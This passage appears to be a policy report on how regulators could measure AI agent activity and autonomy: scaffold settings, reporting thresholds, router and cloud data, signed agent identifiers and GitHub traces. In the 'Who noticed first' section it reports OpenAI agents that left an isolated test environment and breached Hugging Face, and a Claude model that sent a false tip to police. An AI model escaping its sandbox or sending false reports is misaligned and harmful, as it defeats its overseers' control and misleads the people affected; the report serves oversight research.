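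The figures Cursor has published mostly concern productivity, which is what its customers want to know about. Cursor could probably use the same logs to report on running time, approvals and permissions, but a vendor has less reason to publish those figures, especially if they make its product look risky. A legal reporting duty would therefore have to specify which figures to publish.

### Judging a scaffold from its code

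Regulators can learn something about open-source scaffolds even when the publisher has no usage data. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes reading the code that runs an agent and scoring how much freedom it gives the agent. This avoids the expense of running the agent and the risk that it does damage during the test.

The researchers first asked how much impact an agent can have and how much oversight people have of it. They divided these two questions into five attributes, defined a lower, middle and higher level of autonomy for each, and identified the corresponding settings in AutoGen. The setting for human involvement, for example, is `human_input_mode`. `ALWAYS` makes an agent ask for input after every step, `TERMINATE` (the middle level) lets it continue until a person ends the run, and `NEVER` lets it continue without asking.

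Three researchers applied the scheme to ten applications built with AutoGen. They chose five for their popularity on GitHub and five that they considered significant in other ways. The table shows the two ends of each scale and how many applications the researchers agreed to put at the higher end.

| Attribute | What the researchers looked for | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications at the higher level |
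|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Permission to run code | Conversation only | Any action that code can perform | 8 of 10 |
| Environment | Use of a container that separates the agent from the rest of the computer; browser settings | A container with further limits, such as on internet access | Access to both the internet and the computer | 7 of 10 |
| Orchestration | A limit on rounds of interaction between agents | A fixed sequence | No limit | 3 of 10 |
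| Human involvement | When agents ask for input | After every step | Never | 7 of 10 |
| Observability | Logs, displays and explanations | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 |

Agreement between the researchers was reasonable overall, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.30 for actions, arguably the most important attribute for risk. An application's developers can write their own tools or add a second framework, so AutoGen's settings may not show everything an agent can do. Agreement on observability was 0.47, partly because the researchers found it hard to distinguish logs that help programmers from information that helps users.

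Human involvement produced more agreement, but the setting can still mislead. An application may have one agent that talks to the user and several others that work without asking anyone. A reviewer searching the code would find a human in the loop, even though most of the work happens without one. Cihon and colleagues also ask how to compare an agent that seeks approval for every mouse click with one that seeks it only after several searches have failed. That depends on what the agent does between approvals, which a single setting does not describe.

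The study suggests that publishers have some influence through default settings, even without usage data. Cihon and colleagues report that the applications mostly kept AutoGen's defaults, although one, Composio, consistently let agents run code outside the protective container. But they also scored seven of the ten applications at the higher level for environment, which is hard to reconcile with that finding because AutoGen uses a container by default. Ten applications are also too few to show how most programmers treat defaults.

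Code inspection could replace a publisher's account of what its open-source scaffold permits. It could also let a regulator compare hundreds of projects, if AI models can grade them reliably, as the researchers hope. Inspecting most commercial products would require legal access to their code, since 23 of the 30 agents in the index are fully closed.

Inspecting a scaffold's code cannot replace a report on how it is used. Suppose two companies install the same scaffold with identical settings, and one runs ten sessions on test data while the other runs 10,000 on its customers' accounts. A code inspection would give both the same score. The score would not change either if employees at the second company stopped reading what they approved, or if a better model began to take on riskier work. A deployer can also change the settings in a private copy that no inspector sees.

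Deployers could still usefully report their agents' settings. A small company may not be able to classify thousands of tool calls, but it can state whether its agents run code, whether they use a container and when they ask for approval. If it also reported its number of sessions, a regulator could estimate how much activity takes place under each combination of settings.

### Whether a size threshold would catch most activity

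The main objection to this approach is that there are too many deployers and most are too small to report. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents, from 1,993 companies, said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The data that Borri and colleagues studied include millions of accounts on OpenRouter alone, which they estimate handles only about 2% of the world's AI token use. A one-person business that runs a booking agent has no staff to prepare statistics, and no regulator could check millions of reports.

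The objection is weaker against requiring vendors to report. One directory listed more than 600 agentic systems and products in 2025, a manageable number for a regulator, and each vendor could report on all its customers together. In-house builders are harder to cover because each would have to report for itself. The usual reply is to exempt small organisations and collect reports from the few that account for most of the activity.

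Some evidence suggests that activity is concentrated enough for this kind of reporting to work. The most active 10% of Cursor's users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over a recent four-week period. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the finances of public companies and found that adoption in the United States was concentrated among larger and more valuable firms.

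Neither finding shows how much agent activity a reporting threshold would cover. Cursor's figure ranks individual people, while a threshold would apply to organisations. A company with 5,000 moderate users could outrank the heaviest single user, so use by organisation may be more concentrated than use by person. Chatterji and colleagues describe which public companies bought a general AI service. They don't report how many tool calls those companies' agents made, and their comparison leaves out private companies. A direct test would rank deployers by their agents' activity and calculate the combined share of the largest. Borri and colleagues have data on tokens and spending for each account, which could support such a test for OpenRouter's customers.

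The choice of threshold matters too. Staufer and colleagues selected prominent agents using criteria such as a company value of at least $1 billion, 10,000 web searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub. These would be poor thresholds for a reporting duty, because a company with three employees can run thousands of agents. Spending on models is closer to what a regulator wants to measure, and a company can read it from its invoices. But Borri and colleagues found that the price of tokens in requests that call tools has fallen. If this continues, a fixed dollar threshold would exempt more and more activity. Companies that host their own models would also have no invoices for tokens.

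A threshold would also distort the picture of ordinary use. In Cursor's most engaged group, 86.6% of users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the middle of the ranking and the top tenth. On one day in June 2026, 81% of power users and 15% of median users had agents that started further agents. Reports from the heaviest users would therefore describe much of the activity accurately but make the typical user look far more adventurous than they are. They could also miss a small group using agents for crime, which would matter even if its activity were a tiny share of the total.

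Vendor reports would cover many deployers below the threshold, because a small company that uses a hosted product would appear in its vendor's totals. That leaves small organisations and individuals who assemble their own agents, often with open-source scaffolds. A regulator could survey a random sample of them, much as statistical agencies survey small businesses. With answers from 1,000 deployers, it could estimate the share that let agents act without approval to within about three percentage points. Its estimate of their total activity would be much less precise if a few of them ran most of the agents. The regulator would also need a list to sample from, but people who download a free scaffold do not have to register anywhere.

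## The case for reporting by routers, hosts and cloud companies

People who assemble their own agents may not register with anyone, but unless they can run a model on their own hardware, they need access through someone else. Many get it from a router, an inference host or a cloud company. These intermediaries already have accounts for customers that a regulator would struggle to find, and a single intermediary's report could cover models from many developers.

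Open-weight models provide the best argument for having routers, hosts and cloud companies report. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models' parameters and receives no record of the requests that other companies' servers handle, but a router that passes on those requests has one. Aubakirova and colleagues counted 14.4 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter between November 2024 and November 2025, though some of those requests may have gone to DeepSeek's own servers. OpenAI's open-weight models had another 1.65 trillion, and OpenAI would have no record of the requests that other companies hosted.

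Intermediaries also handle some of the closed-model traffic that developers' statistics leave out, such as requests to Claude that a cloud company serves on its own platform.

A router can also follow customers who change developers. In their study of stock returns, Borri and colleagues looked at accounts that had just started using models from one of five leading developers. In the twelfth week, only 6% to 13% of them were still using that developer's models. The router could tell whether the others had stopped using AI or moved to a competitor, but the developer could not.

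This wider view matters less often within a single application, because only about 36% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in April 2026. For applications that used one model, a router's report would add the most where that model was open-weight and its developer had no data.

### What OpenRouter records

OpenRouter is a useful test because two groups of researchers have published studies of its records. It logs each request's time, model, length in tokens, host and cost, and whether the customer cancelled it. Researchers infer each customer's location from the account's billing details, which can give the wrong location if a multinational pays for all its offices from one country.

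A router can count tool use without reading any text, because each response comes with a finish reason, a short code for why the model stopped. The code is `tool_calls` if the model has requested a tool and needs the result to continue, while a completed answer gets a code for a normal ending. Researchers count all the tokens in a `tool_calls` request, including the prompt, as agentic tokens. In the bug-fixing example, 18 of the 25 requests that went through the router would count, but the other seven would not, although they belonged to the same run.

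Since September 2025, OpenRouter has also recorded whether a request offered the model any tools. More requests offer tools than lead to a tool call, because a model may not use the tools available to it. Aubakirova and colleagues left this measure out of their study because its history was too short. A regulator could ask for both measures. Tokens from responses that end in a tool call would give a low estimate of agent traffic, and tokens from all requests that offer tools would give a high one.

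### Tokens and dollars on open-weight models

Open-weight models reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Much of the growth came from Chinese models, whose weekly share rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. But more than half of the open-weight tokens were for roleplay, such as interactive stories and games, and only 15% to 20% were for programming. Open-weight models therefore probably accounted for well under a third of agent activity at that time.

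The share later rose further. An appendix to the stock-returns study by Borri and colleagues gives these figures for the week of 13 April 2026:

| Models | Share of requests | Share of tokens | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 45.2% | 48.4% | 15.3% |
| Closed | 54.8% | 51.6% | 84.7% |

By these figures, customers paid about five times as much per token for closed models. If a regulator set its reporting threshold in dollars, a company that used only open-weight models could process about five times as many tokens before it had to report as one that used only closed models. The unit also affects which developers look important. Between January 2024 and April 2026, OpenRouter's traffic became less concentrated among developers when measured in tokens but more concentrated when measured in dollars. A reporting duty on the few developers that earn the most would cover most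 of the spending but could miss close to half of the tokens.

A regulator also could not easily estimate open-weight activity from reports on closed models. In their labour-market study, Borri and colleagues calculated the weekly growth of agentic tokens for open-weight and closed models and found a correlation of only 0.04. Both may still rise over a year, but growth in one is almost no help in predicting growth in the other in any given week.

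### The growth of agentic tokens

The same study of jobs contains the longest published series on agentic tokens. OpenRouter gave Borri and colleagues anonymised data covering about two quadrillion tokens, of which 1.1 quadrillion were agentic. The table shows selected months from the series.

| Month | Share of tokens that were agentic | Agentic tokens, in trillions | All tokens, in trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
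| January 2025 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 2.23 |
| May 2025 | 15.4% | 1.51 | 9.86 |
| June 2025 | 8.5% | 0.82 | 9.68 |
| September 2025 | 8.5% | 1.82 | 21.42 |
| December 2025 | 21.5% | 5.60 | 26.01 |
| March 2026 | 50.6% | 38.90 | 76.89 |
| June 2026 | 63.8% | 120.16 | 188.34 |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 76.8% | 371.10 | 483.26 |

The starting figure is too low because OpenRouter began recording tool calls only on 18 January, while the total covers the whole month. This hardly affects the trend, since the share in February was only 1.0%. The share stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% from June to September 2025. It has risen every month since Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, although other companies also released new models that autumn.

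Tokens from responses that did not end in a tool call grew about fiftyfold over the period, from 2.2 trillion to 112 trillion a month, so agents did not simply replace other uses. Between May and June 2025, agentic tokens fell by almost half while total traffic barely changed. This could happen if one very large customer left, but monthly totals can't confirm it. A regulator would also need to know how much of the traffic came from the largest accounts.

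The 76.8% applies to OpenRouter, which handles only about 2% of the world's tokens and probably has a larger share of programmers among its customers than AI services in general. Even on OpenRouter, the result depends on the definition of an agent. Between June and October 2026, OpenRouter used a classifier to sort about 0.1% of requests by task. Agent tasks, such as carrying out a workflow or planning several steps, made up 33.3% of the sampled tokens, and coding another 33.2%. Many coding requests presumably come from agents too, so agents' share of tokens could be from a third to well over half.

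Agent and coding tasks together made up two-thirds of the tokens in the sample but only about a quarter of the requests. An agent request used 48,282 tokens on average and a coding request used 61,007, compared with 9,477 for other requests.

### What agentic tokens leave out

Agentic tokens measure how much text models process when they request tools, which is a poor guide to how independently agents work. A programmer who approves each of an agent's 20 tool calls could generate as many agentic tokens as one who lets the agent make them without approval. A chatbot that looks up the weather once also adds to the total, although few people would call that autonomous.

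The finish reason records only that the model asked for a tool, though Aubakirova and colleagues describe it as evidence that a tool was invoked. The scaffold still has to run the tool, and if the user refuses permission, the router's record stays the same. The measure also misses actions in some scaffolds, which have the model write commands as ordinary text and then extract and run them, so the response appears to end normally. If such a scaffold switched to formal tool calls, agentic tokens would rise without any change in what its agents did.

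Token counts also exaggerate long sessions, because the scaffold normally resends the whole transcript with each call. In an invented example, an agent's first call processes 5,000 tokens and each later call processes 1,000 more than the one before. After *n* calls, the total is

5,000*n* + 500*n*(*n* − 1).

Ten calls use 95,000 tokens and 20 calls use 290,000, so doubling the number of actions roughly triples the number of tokens. If the scaffold summarised the transcript after the tenth call and started again from 5,000 tokens, the same 20 calls would use 190,000. Judged by token counts, agents would therefore look less active on a scaffold that uses fewer tokens for the same actions.

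By April 2026, between two-fifths and half of all tokens on OpenRouter were repeated prompt text that the service had stored and did not need to process again, according to the stock-returns study by Borri and colleagues. A router could reduce the distortion this repetition causes by leaving stored text out of its token count, or by reporting the number of tool requests alongside that count. Neither change would show whether anyone was supervising the agent.

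### What hosts and cloud companies can see

An inference host needs the full text of each request to run the model, which is more than a router needs. The host could have another model read that text and judge whether an action was reversible, much as Anthropic does. Unless its contracts forbid it, the host could do this for open-weight models whose developers have no data. But when a request comes through a router, the host's customer is the router, so the host may not know who is running the agent. A router can also send successive requests to different hosts, so each has only part of a session.

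A company that rents out processors may know only who is paying, which machines they use and for how long. The customer installs the model and the scaffold and may encrypt the traffic. A machine that runs agents all night could look the same on the bill as one that transcribes audio or trains a small model. Machine time sets an upper limit on how many tokens a customer could have processed, but it does not show how many tool calls, if any, those tokens led to.

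In the bug-fixing example, the programmer made 15 model calls on the laptop. If the programmer had sent them to an inference host instead, the host would have received the text of all 15, including the 12 tool requests. If the programmer had installed the same model on a rented processor, the cloud company might have recorded only about 15 minutes of use.

The largest cloud companies both host open-weight models and rent out processors. If a customer moved a model from the hosted service to processors rented from the same company, the company would have only a billing record of machine time instead of a detailed record of the model's use. A reporting duty would therefore have to apply to particular services rather than to cloud companies in general, and it would give customers with something to hide a reason to rent processors.

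Reports from several intermediaries would also overlap. If a request passes through OpenRouter to a host that rents its machines from a cloud company, all three have a record of it, and adding their reports together would count it more than once. To prevent this, each company could report traffic from its own customers separately from traffic from other intermediaries.

### Asking large customers for proof

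Since a company that rents out processors can report so little itself, it could check that its customers keep records. Chan and colleagues suggest this for agents that no outside company deploys, such as one that a business downloads and runs on rented machines. They also suggest it for people who combine systems from several providers, none of which handles enough of the work to justify monitoring it. A criminal might combine systems this way to avoid detection.

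Under their proposal, the compute provider looks for customers with unusually large use, works out whether they are running agents, and asks those that are to show they have visibility measures. These could include activity logs, real-time monitoring for problems, or identifiers on the agents' requests. Large deployments are the natural place to start because they can do more damage and are hard to hide from the compute provider. Most businesses already rent computing power because it is cheaper than owning hardware.

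The provider would not have to read anyone's prompts, and the customer would keep the logs. A regulator would get a list of the largest organisations that run their own agents, so it could ask them for figures and see which had failed to report.

The second step is the difficult one. Chan and colleagues describe only what could follow if a provider can tell which deployments are running agents, and it will rarely be able to tell from machine time alone. The provider could ask customers to declare what they are doing, but a customer could lie, or split the work among several accounts so that none looked large. Computing power is also only a rough guide to risk, since an agent that makes payments may need just a small model and one processor.

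Know-your-customer rules, which banks use to verify customers' identities, would help when a customer splits its use across several accounts or companies. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to extend these rules to compute providers for the most advanced AI. If providers verified identities and a regulator could compare their records, the regulator could add up each customer's use. If an agent caused harm, investigators could also find out who had rented the server it ran on.

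But an identity check doesn't reveal what the agents do, and it covers only the provider's direct customer. When that customer is an inference host, the cloud company has verified the host but not the thousands of people who use it. The host and any router would need to run their own checks. Even then, identity information is easily lost between companies. OpenRouter, for example, passes on only hashed identifiers.

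### Privacy and concentrated power

Chan and colleagues themselves worry about this approach. A handful of companies supply most of the world's rented computing power, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. As people hand more of their affairs to agents, records of agents' activity reveal more about people's lives, and they are easier to collect because they pass through a few companies. Governments or the companies themselves could misuse these records, and attackers could steal them from a provider with poor security.

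One reply is that a regulator rarely needs individual records. The monthly table of agentic tokens above has no information about individual customers, and a router could publish one like it every month. Chan and colleagues suggest releasing summary statistics with differential privacy, which adds small random errors so that nobody can work out whether a given person's data were included. Officials who needed named records could be required to show a strong reason or get approval from an independent third party. These measures would protect people's privacy from the regulator better than from the intermediary, which would still hold the detailed data. Summary statistics would also hide small groups of dangerous users, much as Anthropic's minimum cluster sizes do.

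Another reply is to collect identifying details only from the largest users. American regulators already do this in futures markets, where traders above a set size must be identified so that officials can combine their positions across brokers. Figures from OpenRouter suggest that such a threshold could exempt most users and still cover most of the traffic. According to the appendix by Borri and colleagues, the average account used 15.9 million tokens in total between January 2024 and April 2026, but half of the accounts used fewer than 289,000 and nine in ten used fewer than 22.6 million. Even if every account in the bottom 90% had used as many tokens as the published percentiles allow, together they would have used only about 26% of the total, so the top tenth must have used at least 73%.

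This is stronger evidence for a threshold than Cursor's ranking of individual users, because it covers many products and developers. However, the figures include all tokens, not just agentic ones, and one company may have several accounts.

Customers could also choose whether to let anyone analyse their text. OpenRouter offers a discount to those who agree, and for the study by Aubakirova and colleagues it classified about 0.25% of all prompts and responses. The classifier ran in an isolated service, kept nothing after assigning a category, and passed on only total counts. The sample was large enough, since 0.25% of billions of requests is millions. But customers selected themselves. A hospital or a bank is less likely to let its prompts be analysed for a discount, and a criminal has a strong reason to refuse. The sample could therefore leave out both the most heavily supervised agents and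 the most dangerous ones.

The classifier also read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or about 250 tokens, while programming prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens. With an agent, the first 1,000 characters are likely to be the scaffold's standing instructions. They might show that the agent writes software, but not that it is about to delete a database. Reading further would give better information but remove some of the privacy that made the scheme acceptable.

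None of these replies does much to address concentrated power. A cloud company that can require proof of monitoring as a condition of service would gain influence over how its customers run their agents, and it may sell competing agents itself. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards, to learn where monitoring is useful before any law requires it, and more openness about the data that companies collect and governments request from them. They accept that a voluntary scheme may not reveal malicious use. A compulsory scheme would also have trouble detecting it, since customers who want to avoid a router's report can buy directly from a developer, use a router in another country or run an open-weight model themselves.

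## The case for reporting by the websites and tools agents use

An agent that books a flight has to send a request to an airline or a travel site, however the customer gets access to the model. The model may run on a home computer, and the scaffold may be a private program unknown to regulators, but the request still reaches an organisation with its own records. Websites and tool providers could therefore report on agents that no developer, vendor or router sees.

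The operators of websites and tools also know what an agent's actions led to. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades that Claude ordered took place, but a broker that received the orders would know. Chan and colleagues expect a deployer's logs to be better for understanding how a tool affects an agent, and a tool provider's logs for understanding the tool's own impact. Tool providers already have a reason to keep such logs, because they can use them to prevent abuse.

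Some agents look like ordinary browsers to a website, so a site can report on agents reliably only if the agents identify themselves.

### What an agent identifier contains

Chan and colleagues describe choices in designing an agent identifier, including which of the agent's outputs carry it and who can read it. A rule might require identifiers only for significant actions, such as purchases. The identifier could be a watermark on an image or an extra line of text in a web request. In a bank transfer, it could be readable by the bank, the person receiving the money, or both.

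The last choice is how specific the identifier is. A signal that an agent is acting would be enough for an airline to measure the share of bookings agents make. To link several bookings to the same agent, or to find out who is responsible for one of them, it would need an identifier unique to that agent.

An identifier can also point to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, which might list the agent's goal, permissions and tools, test results for the underlying system, and the people and companies responsible. If people complained that an agent was running a financial scam, a regulator could look up its card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. A website could also use the card to learn things it cannot observe, such as whether a person or another agent started the work. But much of this information would come from the deployer, so the website would have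 to trust the deployer or ask for independent certification.

### How a signed web request works

The Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing identifiers for automated web traffic. Its main proposal is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), by engineers at Cloudflare and Google. Many websites now recognise automated visitors by their network address or by a label in each request that names the sender's software. Meunier and Major point out that the label is easy to fake, and that it is hard to tell whose agent is using an address on a rented cloud machine because these addresses have several layers of ownership.

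Under their proposal, the agent's provider creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps one secret, and publishes the other at a web address. When the agent sends a request, its software uses the secret key to sign at least the name of the website, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the website can record the address as the agent's identifier.

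A valid signature proves only that whoever signed the request had a key published at that address, not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. A website could still use the addresses to sort its records and report how many purchases or complaints came from each provider's agents. It could not count users this way, because thousands of customers might share one provider's key and, to protect privacy, Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people. To find the person behind a request, a regulator would have to ask the provider, which may not have kept a log.

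The signature is also weak evidence of what the agent asked for. In its basic form, it is valid for any request to the same website until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. An agent can extend the signature to cover the page and the contents of the request, but the draft doesn't require this. A bank that needed proof that an agent had ordered a specific transfer would have to require the extended signature.

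A website can check signatures itself or leave this to a proxy, a service that handles requests before they reach the site. A proxy company such as Cloudflare, which serves many websites, could publish combined figures on signed traffic, including traffic to sites too small to produce their own statistics. However, it might not know whether a customer later cancelled an order.

The working group has adopted the proposal, but Meunier and Major's text was still a draft as of September 2026. A related individual submission, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier's draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), sets out a format for publishing an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The format resembles the card that Chan and colleagues proposed, though their card could also describe the goal and permissions of one user's agent.

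### Agents' traces on GitHub

Researchers can already study some agents through the sites that receive their work, without a new standard, because many coding agents can be identified on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. For *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) collected 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had made in 116,211 projects by 1 August 2025. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which uses the data, they recognised the agents by their dedicated accounts, labels that the agents' platforms add, and information attached to commits.

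Li and colleagues also collected comments, reviews and later changes for 33,596 of these pull requests, all from projects with more than 100 stars. This subset includes 28,875 review verdicts, such as approvals or requests for changes. A model developer usually has no record of these later checks. The number of verdicts is not a review rate, because one pull request can receive several verdicts and some reviewers are AI tools.

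OpenAI's Codex made 65% of the pull requests in this smaller set and Claude Code only 1.4%. Those figures are a poor guide to how much people use each product, because Claude Code marks individual commits by default, and programmers can add commits to a project without a pull request.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, counted projects instead of pull requests. They chose 128,018 active projects with at least ten stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and searched them for nearly 200 kinds of trace from 63 agents. By 21 February 2026, 12.1% of the projects contained files written for agents or had settings that mentioned such files. Another 10.1% had commits or pull requests marked as an agent's work but no such files. The researchers checked about 400 examples of each type of trace by hand and found few outright mistakes.

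The same team has produced four estimates with similar methods. The table includes an earlier estimate from *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) and two later ones from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026).

| Date of count | Projects | Share with agent use, low to high estimate |
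|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | GitHub projects | 15% to 19% |
| February 2026 | 128,018 established projects | 22.2% to 28.7% |
| April 2026 | 127,670 established projects | 26.5% to 32.9% |
| April 2026 | 12,794 projects created after August 2025 | 71.8% to 76.2% |

The last row covers only new projects that reached 100 commits within about seven months, which is easier with an agent's help. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour projects built with agents.

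The low estimates count only projects with visible traces. For the high estimate in February, the researchers noted that only 61% of projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. They assumed that agents were equally visible in projects without such files, where they had found 12,951 users from commits and pull requests alone. The true number of users in that group would then be

12,951 ÷ 0.6103 ≈ 21,220.

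Adding the 15,467 projects with agent files or settings gives 28.7% of the sample. But people who keep agent files out of their projects may also be more likely to hide their agents' commits. If only 30% of the users in that group were visible, the overall share would be 46%. On the other hand, some projects with agent files may have stopped using agents. The visible share of agents in active use would then be above 61%, and the high estimate would be too high.

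### Why traces undercount agents

Users can turn off the marks that Claude Code adds to commits, and Codex doesn't sign its commits. Some programmers also check the code an agent writes and then commit it themselves. In all these cases, GitHub receives the agent's work under a person's name.

Robbes and colleagues found signs that projects commonly keep using agents after visible agent commits stop. They looked at the 500 projects with the largest drops among those where such commits had fallen to zero. In half of them, someone had since added or edited instructions for agents, which suggests that these projects were still using agents.

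The size of commits provides weaker evidence. In established projects, the median commit classified as human added 10 lines, compared with 30 for commits marked as an agent's. In newer projects, the figures were 29 and 42. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people's own commits had become so much larger, and hypothesize that many of the commits classified as human came from undetected agents. Human commits might also be larger in new projects because people are writing the code from scratch.

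The traces therefore give a lower bound on how many projects use agents, but not on how much of the code agents wrote. A person may have heavily edited a commit that names an agent as co-author. When a project combines a pull request's commits into one, Robbes and colleagues have to count the entire commit as the agent's work, even if a person wrote most of it.

A reporting duty on GitHub would improve on these studies because GitHub could run the same searches on private projects. Robbes and colleagues expect agent use to be higher in companies, where employers often pay for it. But GitHub would still miss agents whose users had removed the marks.

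### Tools that anyone can download

The tools that developers publish for agents provide broader evidence. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software and data. *How are AI agents used?* analysed 177,436 public MCP tools released between November 2024 and February 2026. It used Claude to sort them into those that read data, those that analyse it, and those that change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. The third group's share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%.

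Counting public tool packages can alert regulators early to new uses of AI agents. A study from a collaboration between the UK's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England found, without requiring any company to file a report, that the number of packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

However, downloads don't measure use. An installed package might be used thousands of times or never, and an automated system might reinstall it every time it starts a new machine. The study had download figures for only a fifth of the packages and treated each installation as one use of every tool inside. The 65% is therefore not the share of agents' actions that change something. The data also leave out private tools and many that run on a provider's own servers, so the results are, according to the study, a lower bound on the actions available to agents.

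Companies that provide tools could fill part of this gap by reporting how often agents call those tools. Packages from registered companies contained only 8,469 of the tools but accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so a regulator could start with relatively few firms. Publishers would still learn little about what agents do with some of these packages. Microsoft's browser-control package, for example, lets an agent visit websites that Microsoft doesn't run. Such general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. A record that an agent used a browser doesn't show whether it read the news or moved money out of an account, but the website it visited would have a record of what it did there.

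### Who noticed first

Two incidents in 2026 show how differently the websites and tools that agents use can perform. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for open-weight models and datasets, disclosed a serious breach and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents responsible were its own. They were running on two of its models, one unreleased, and had left an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation.

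The victim was the first to disclose the breach publicly, but may not have been the first to notice it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it was still unclear in July how OpenAI detected the breach and how quickly. They also argue that state laws on AI incidents may not have required OpenAI to report it. The laws of California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the fourth depends on several conditions that this case may not meet.

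These laws apply to the developers of the most advanced models. A duty on large online services to report break-ins by agents would have covered the Hugging Face breach no matter who built the agents. It would also cover break-ins during developers' internal tests, which do not appear in statistics on customer traffic. But Hugging Face's report alone would have been incomplete, because it was OpenAI that publicly identified the models and explained what they had been doing.

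In the other incident, also in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, and Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam label may have kept the tip from misleading detectives, but it does not show that anyone realised an AI had sent it, since police forces also receive plenty of useless tips from people.

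Two cases are too few to show how often either side notices first. But a company has a strong reason to investigate a break-in, while the police have almost no reason to investigate a false tip that looks like many others. Reports from the receiving side are therefore probably more useful for finding serious damage than for counting ordinary mistakes. If the tip had carried an identifier, the police could have contacted Anthropic the same day.

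### Agents that look like human visitors

Signing is voluntary in the Web Bot Auth draft, and Meunier and Major stress that website operators can't infer anything from a missing signature. The sender could be a person or an agent, and an agent that doesn't sign isn't necessarily trying to hide. Network addresses may not help either, since an agent on a home computer can share its address with the people who live there.

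Suppose a travel site receives 10,000 bookings and 600 come with an agent's signature. The site would report that agents made 6% of its bookings. If agents also made 5% of the other 9,400, the true share would be 10.7%. The site has no direct way to measure the share of unsigned bookings that agents made.

Agents that sign are also likely to behave better than the rest, because the protocol is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. An operator that gets a bad reputation can abandon its address and publish keys at a new one. Fraud rates for signed agents would probably make agents in general look safer than they are.

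Websites can try to detect agents that don't identify themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest tests like the picture puzzles that many sites already use, but warn that these would have to keep working as agents improve. For high-risk actions, a site could ask for proof that a person is present. But agents might forge or steal identity documents, and everyone else would have to give up some privacy to use the site. If sites use detection to block agents or charge them more, operators also have a reason to hide their agents.

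### One piece of a longer session

Even a website that recognises every agent can report only the actions that reach it. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the code-hosting site received three of the agent's 30 tool calls. The other 27 read files, edited code or ran tests on the programmer's laptop, and no outside service would have a record of them. Receiving-side reports will therefore give much better coverage of agents that shop or send messages than of agents that work mainly on their users' own computers.

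An agent that arranges a business trip might use an airline, a hotel and a bank. Each would report one transaction, and a regulator adding up the reports might count three agents. None of the companies would know how long the agent had worked or whether the traveller had approved the whole plan. The bank might ask the traveller to confirm the payment, but it would not know whether the traveller had also checked the flight. Using one identifier for the whole trip would make it possible to match the records, but it would also let companies track the traveller from site to site.

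### Pressure to use approved agents

Websites can count agents, and Chan and colleagues suggest they could also refuse those without identifiers, which would encourage even people who run their own agents to adopt identifiers. A bank, for example, might accept only agents from certain trusted deployers.

Chan and colleagues also warn that if the most useful services accepted only approved agents, people would be under strong pressure to use those agents, even if the companies behind them collected far too much data. They add that approved agents might not suit some users, such as those who need an agent that works in a less common language, and that if nearly everyone relied on a few companies, a fault at one of them could affect a large part of the economy.

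The Web Bot Auth draft avoids some of this by letting anyone publish keys without registering with a central authority or with each website. Chan and colleagues similarly want free, open-source identifiers for people who run their own agents. They cite the non-profit Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates, as a model. But nothing in the Web Bot Auth protocol would stop a website from accepting only a few well-known providers.

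A reporting duty would create less pressure if it required websites to count the agents they recognised but not to turn others away. As another option, Chan and colleagues suggest considering the use of identifiers when deciding a user's legal liability for harm. They would also prioritise high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, over ordinary websites. Banks would be another sensible place to begin, because they already have to verify their customers' identities and keep payment records. Their main new task would be to record whether an agent had placed the order.

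## Open-weight models on private hardware: activity that no report covers

An organisation that publishes an open-weight model receives no data from the copies people download. The files contain the model's parameters and some settings, and they can't send data. The deployer loads them into separate software, which computes each response on the deployer's own machine. Neither step needs an internet connection, so the 15 local model calls in the bug-fixing example would have worked just as well with the laptop offline.

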